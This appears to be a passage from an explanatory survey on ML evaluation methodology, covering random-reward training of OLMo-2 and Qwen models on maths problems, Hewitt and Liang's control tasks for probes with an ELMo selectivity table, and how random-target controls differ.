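A later test weakens the claim that random rewards work only on leaked problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. A version from late in general pre-training gained 4.3 points on average. A version from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data, gained 26.8 points, starting from 13.5%. Four of its eight runs reached 59% or more.

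The effect was unstable across twelve versions from this later stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three versions. The task-focused data may also have included similar problems, so the test rules out recall of the exact questions but not familiarity with this type of question.

Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on the same answers and random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both versions received the same wrong answers with the same rewards, so what the model had learned beforehand must also matter.

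Leaked problems therefore probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that Qwen models can show large gains without a real improvement in ability.

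### Control tasks for probes

A probe tests what information a model's internal state contains. The experimenter freezes the model, records the numbers it computes for each word, and trains a small classifier on them to predict a property such as part of speech. High accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model encodes the property, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels.

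Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "run" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 as both a noun and a verb. The probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Drawing a new random tag for every occurrence would not work as a control, because even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance on new sentences.

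A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
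| Linear, second layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random ones. Its high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could have memorised a tag for almost every word. Reducing it to 10 hidden units removed much of this capacity and lowered its score on real tags by 0.1 points.

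Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy on real tags, but random tags are also easier to learn from it. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help with both tasks.

Selectivity is hard to interpret as a measure of the probe alone, because accuracy on the control task also depends on the model. The random tags depend on the word, and the model's internal state contains information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

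Some recent control tasks test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

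### Why meaningful inputs change the control

Each of these controls removes the information in the labels, as the random target does for images. They differ in what they leave intact and in how the experimenter scores the result.

| Test | What is random | Answers used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels with random labels | Images and labels | New random labels |
| Worked examples in a prompt | Labels in the prompt | True labels |
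| Random rewards | Rewards during training | True answers |
| Control task for a probe | One tag for each word | The same random tags |

A high score on random targets suggests a leak. But when a prompt contains film reviews with random labels, the model can label the next review correctly without a leak, using what it learned before the test. A review that calls a film dull still means the same thing when the word "positive" follows it. Experimenters therefore also need the model's score without any examples, or before any training, to find out what the examples or training added.

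Mao and colleagues came closest to a text version of random pixels by replacing the training questions with random tokens and giving random rewards. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real arithmetic problems. With random tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Picking the best run by its test score uses the right answers, so 68.5% overstates the typical result. But the best of 32 runs without the instruction barely improved, which is good evidence that the instruction mattered even though there was no problem to solve.
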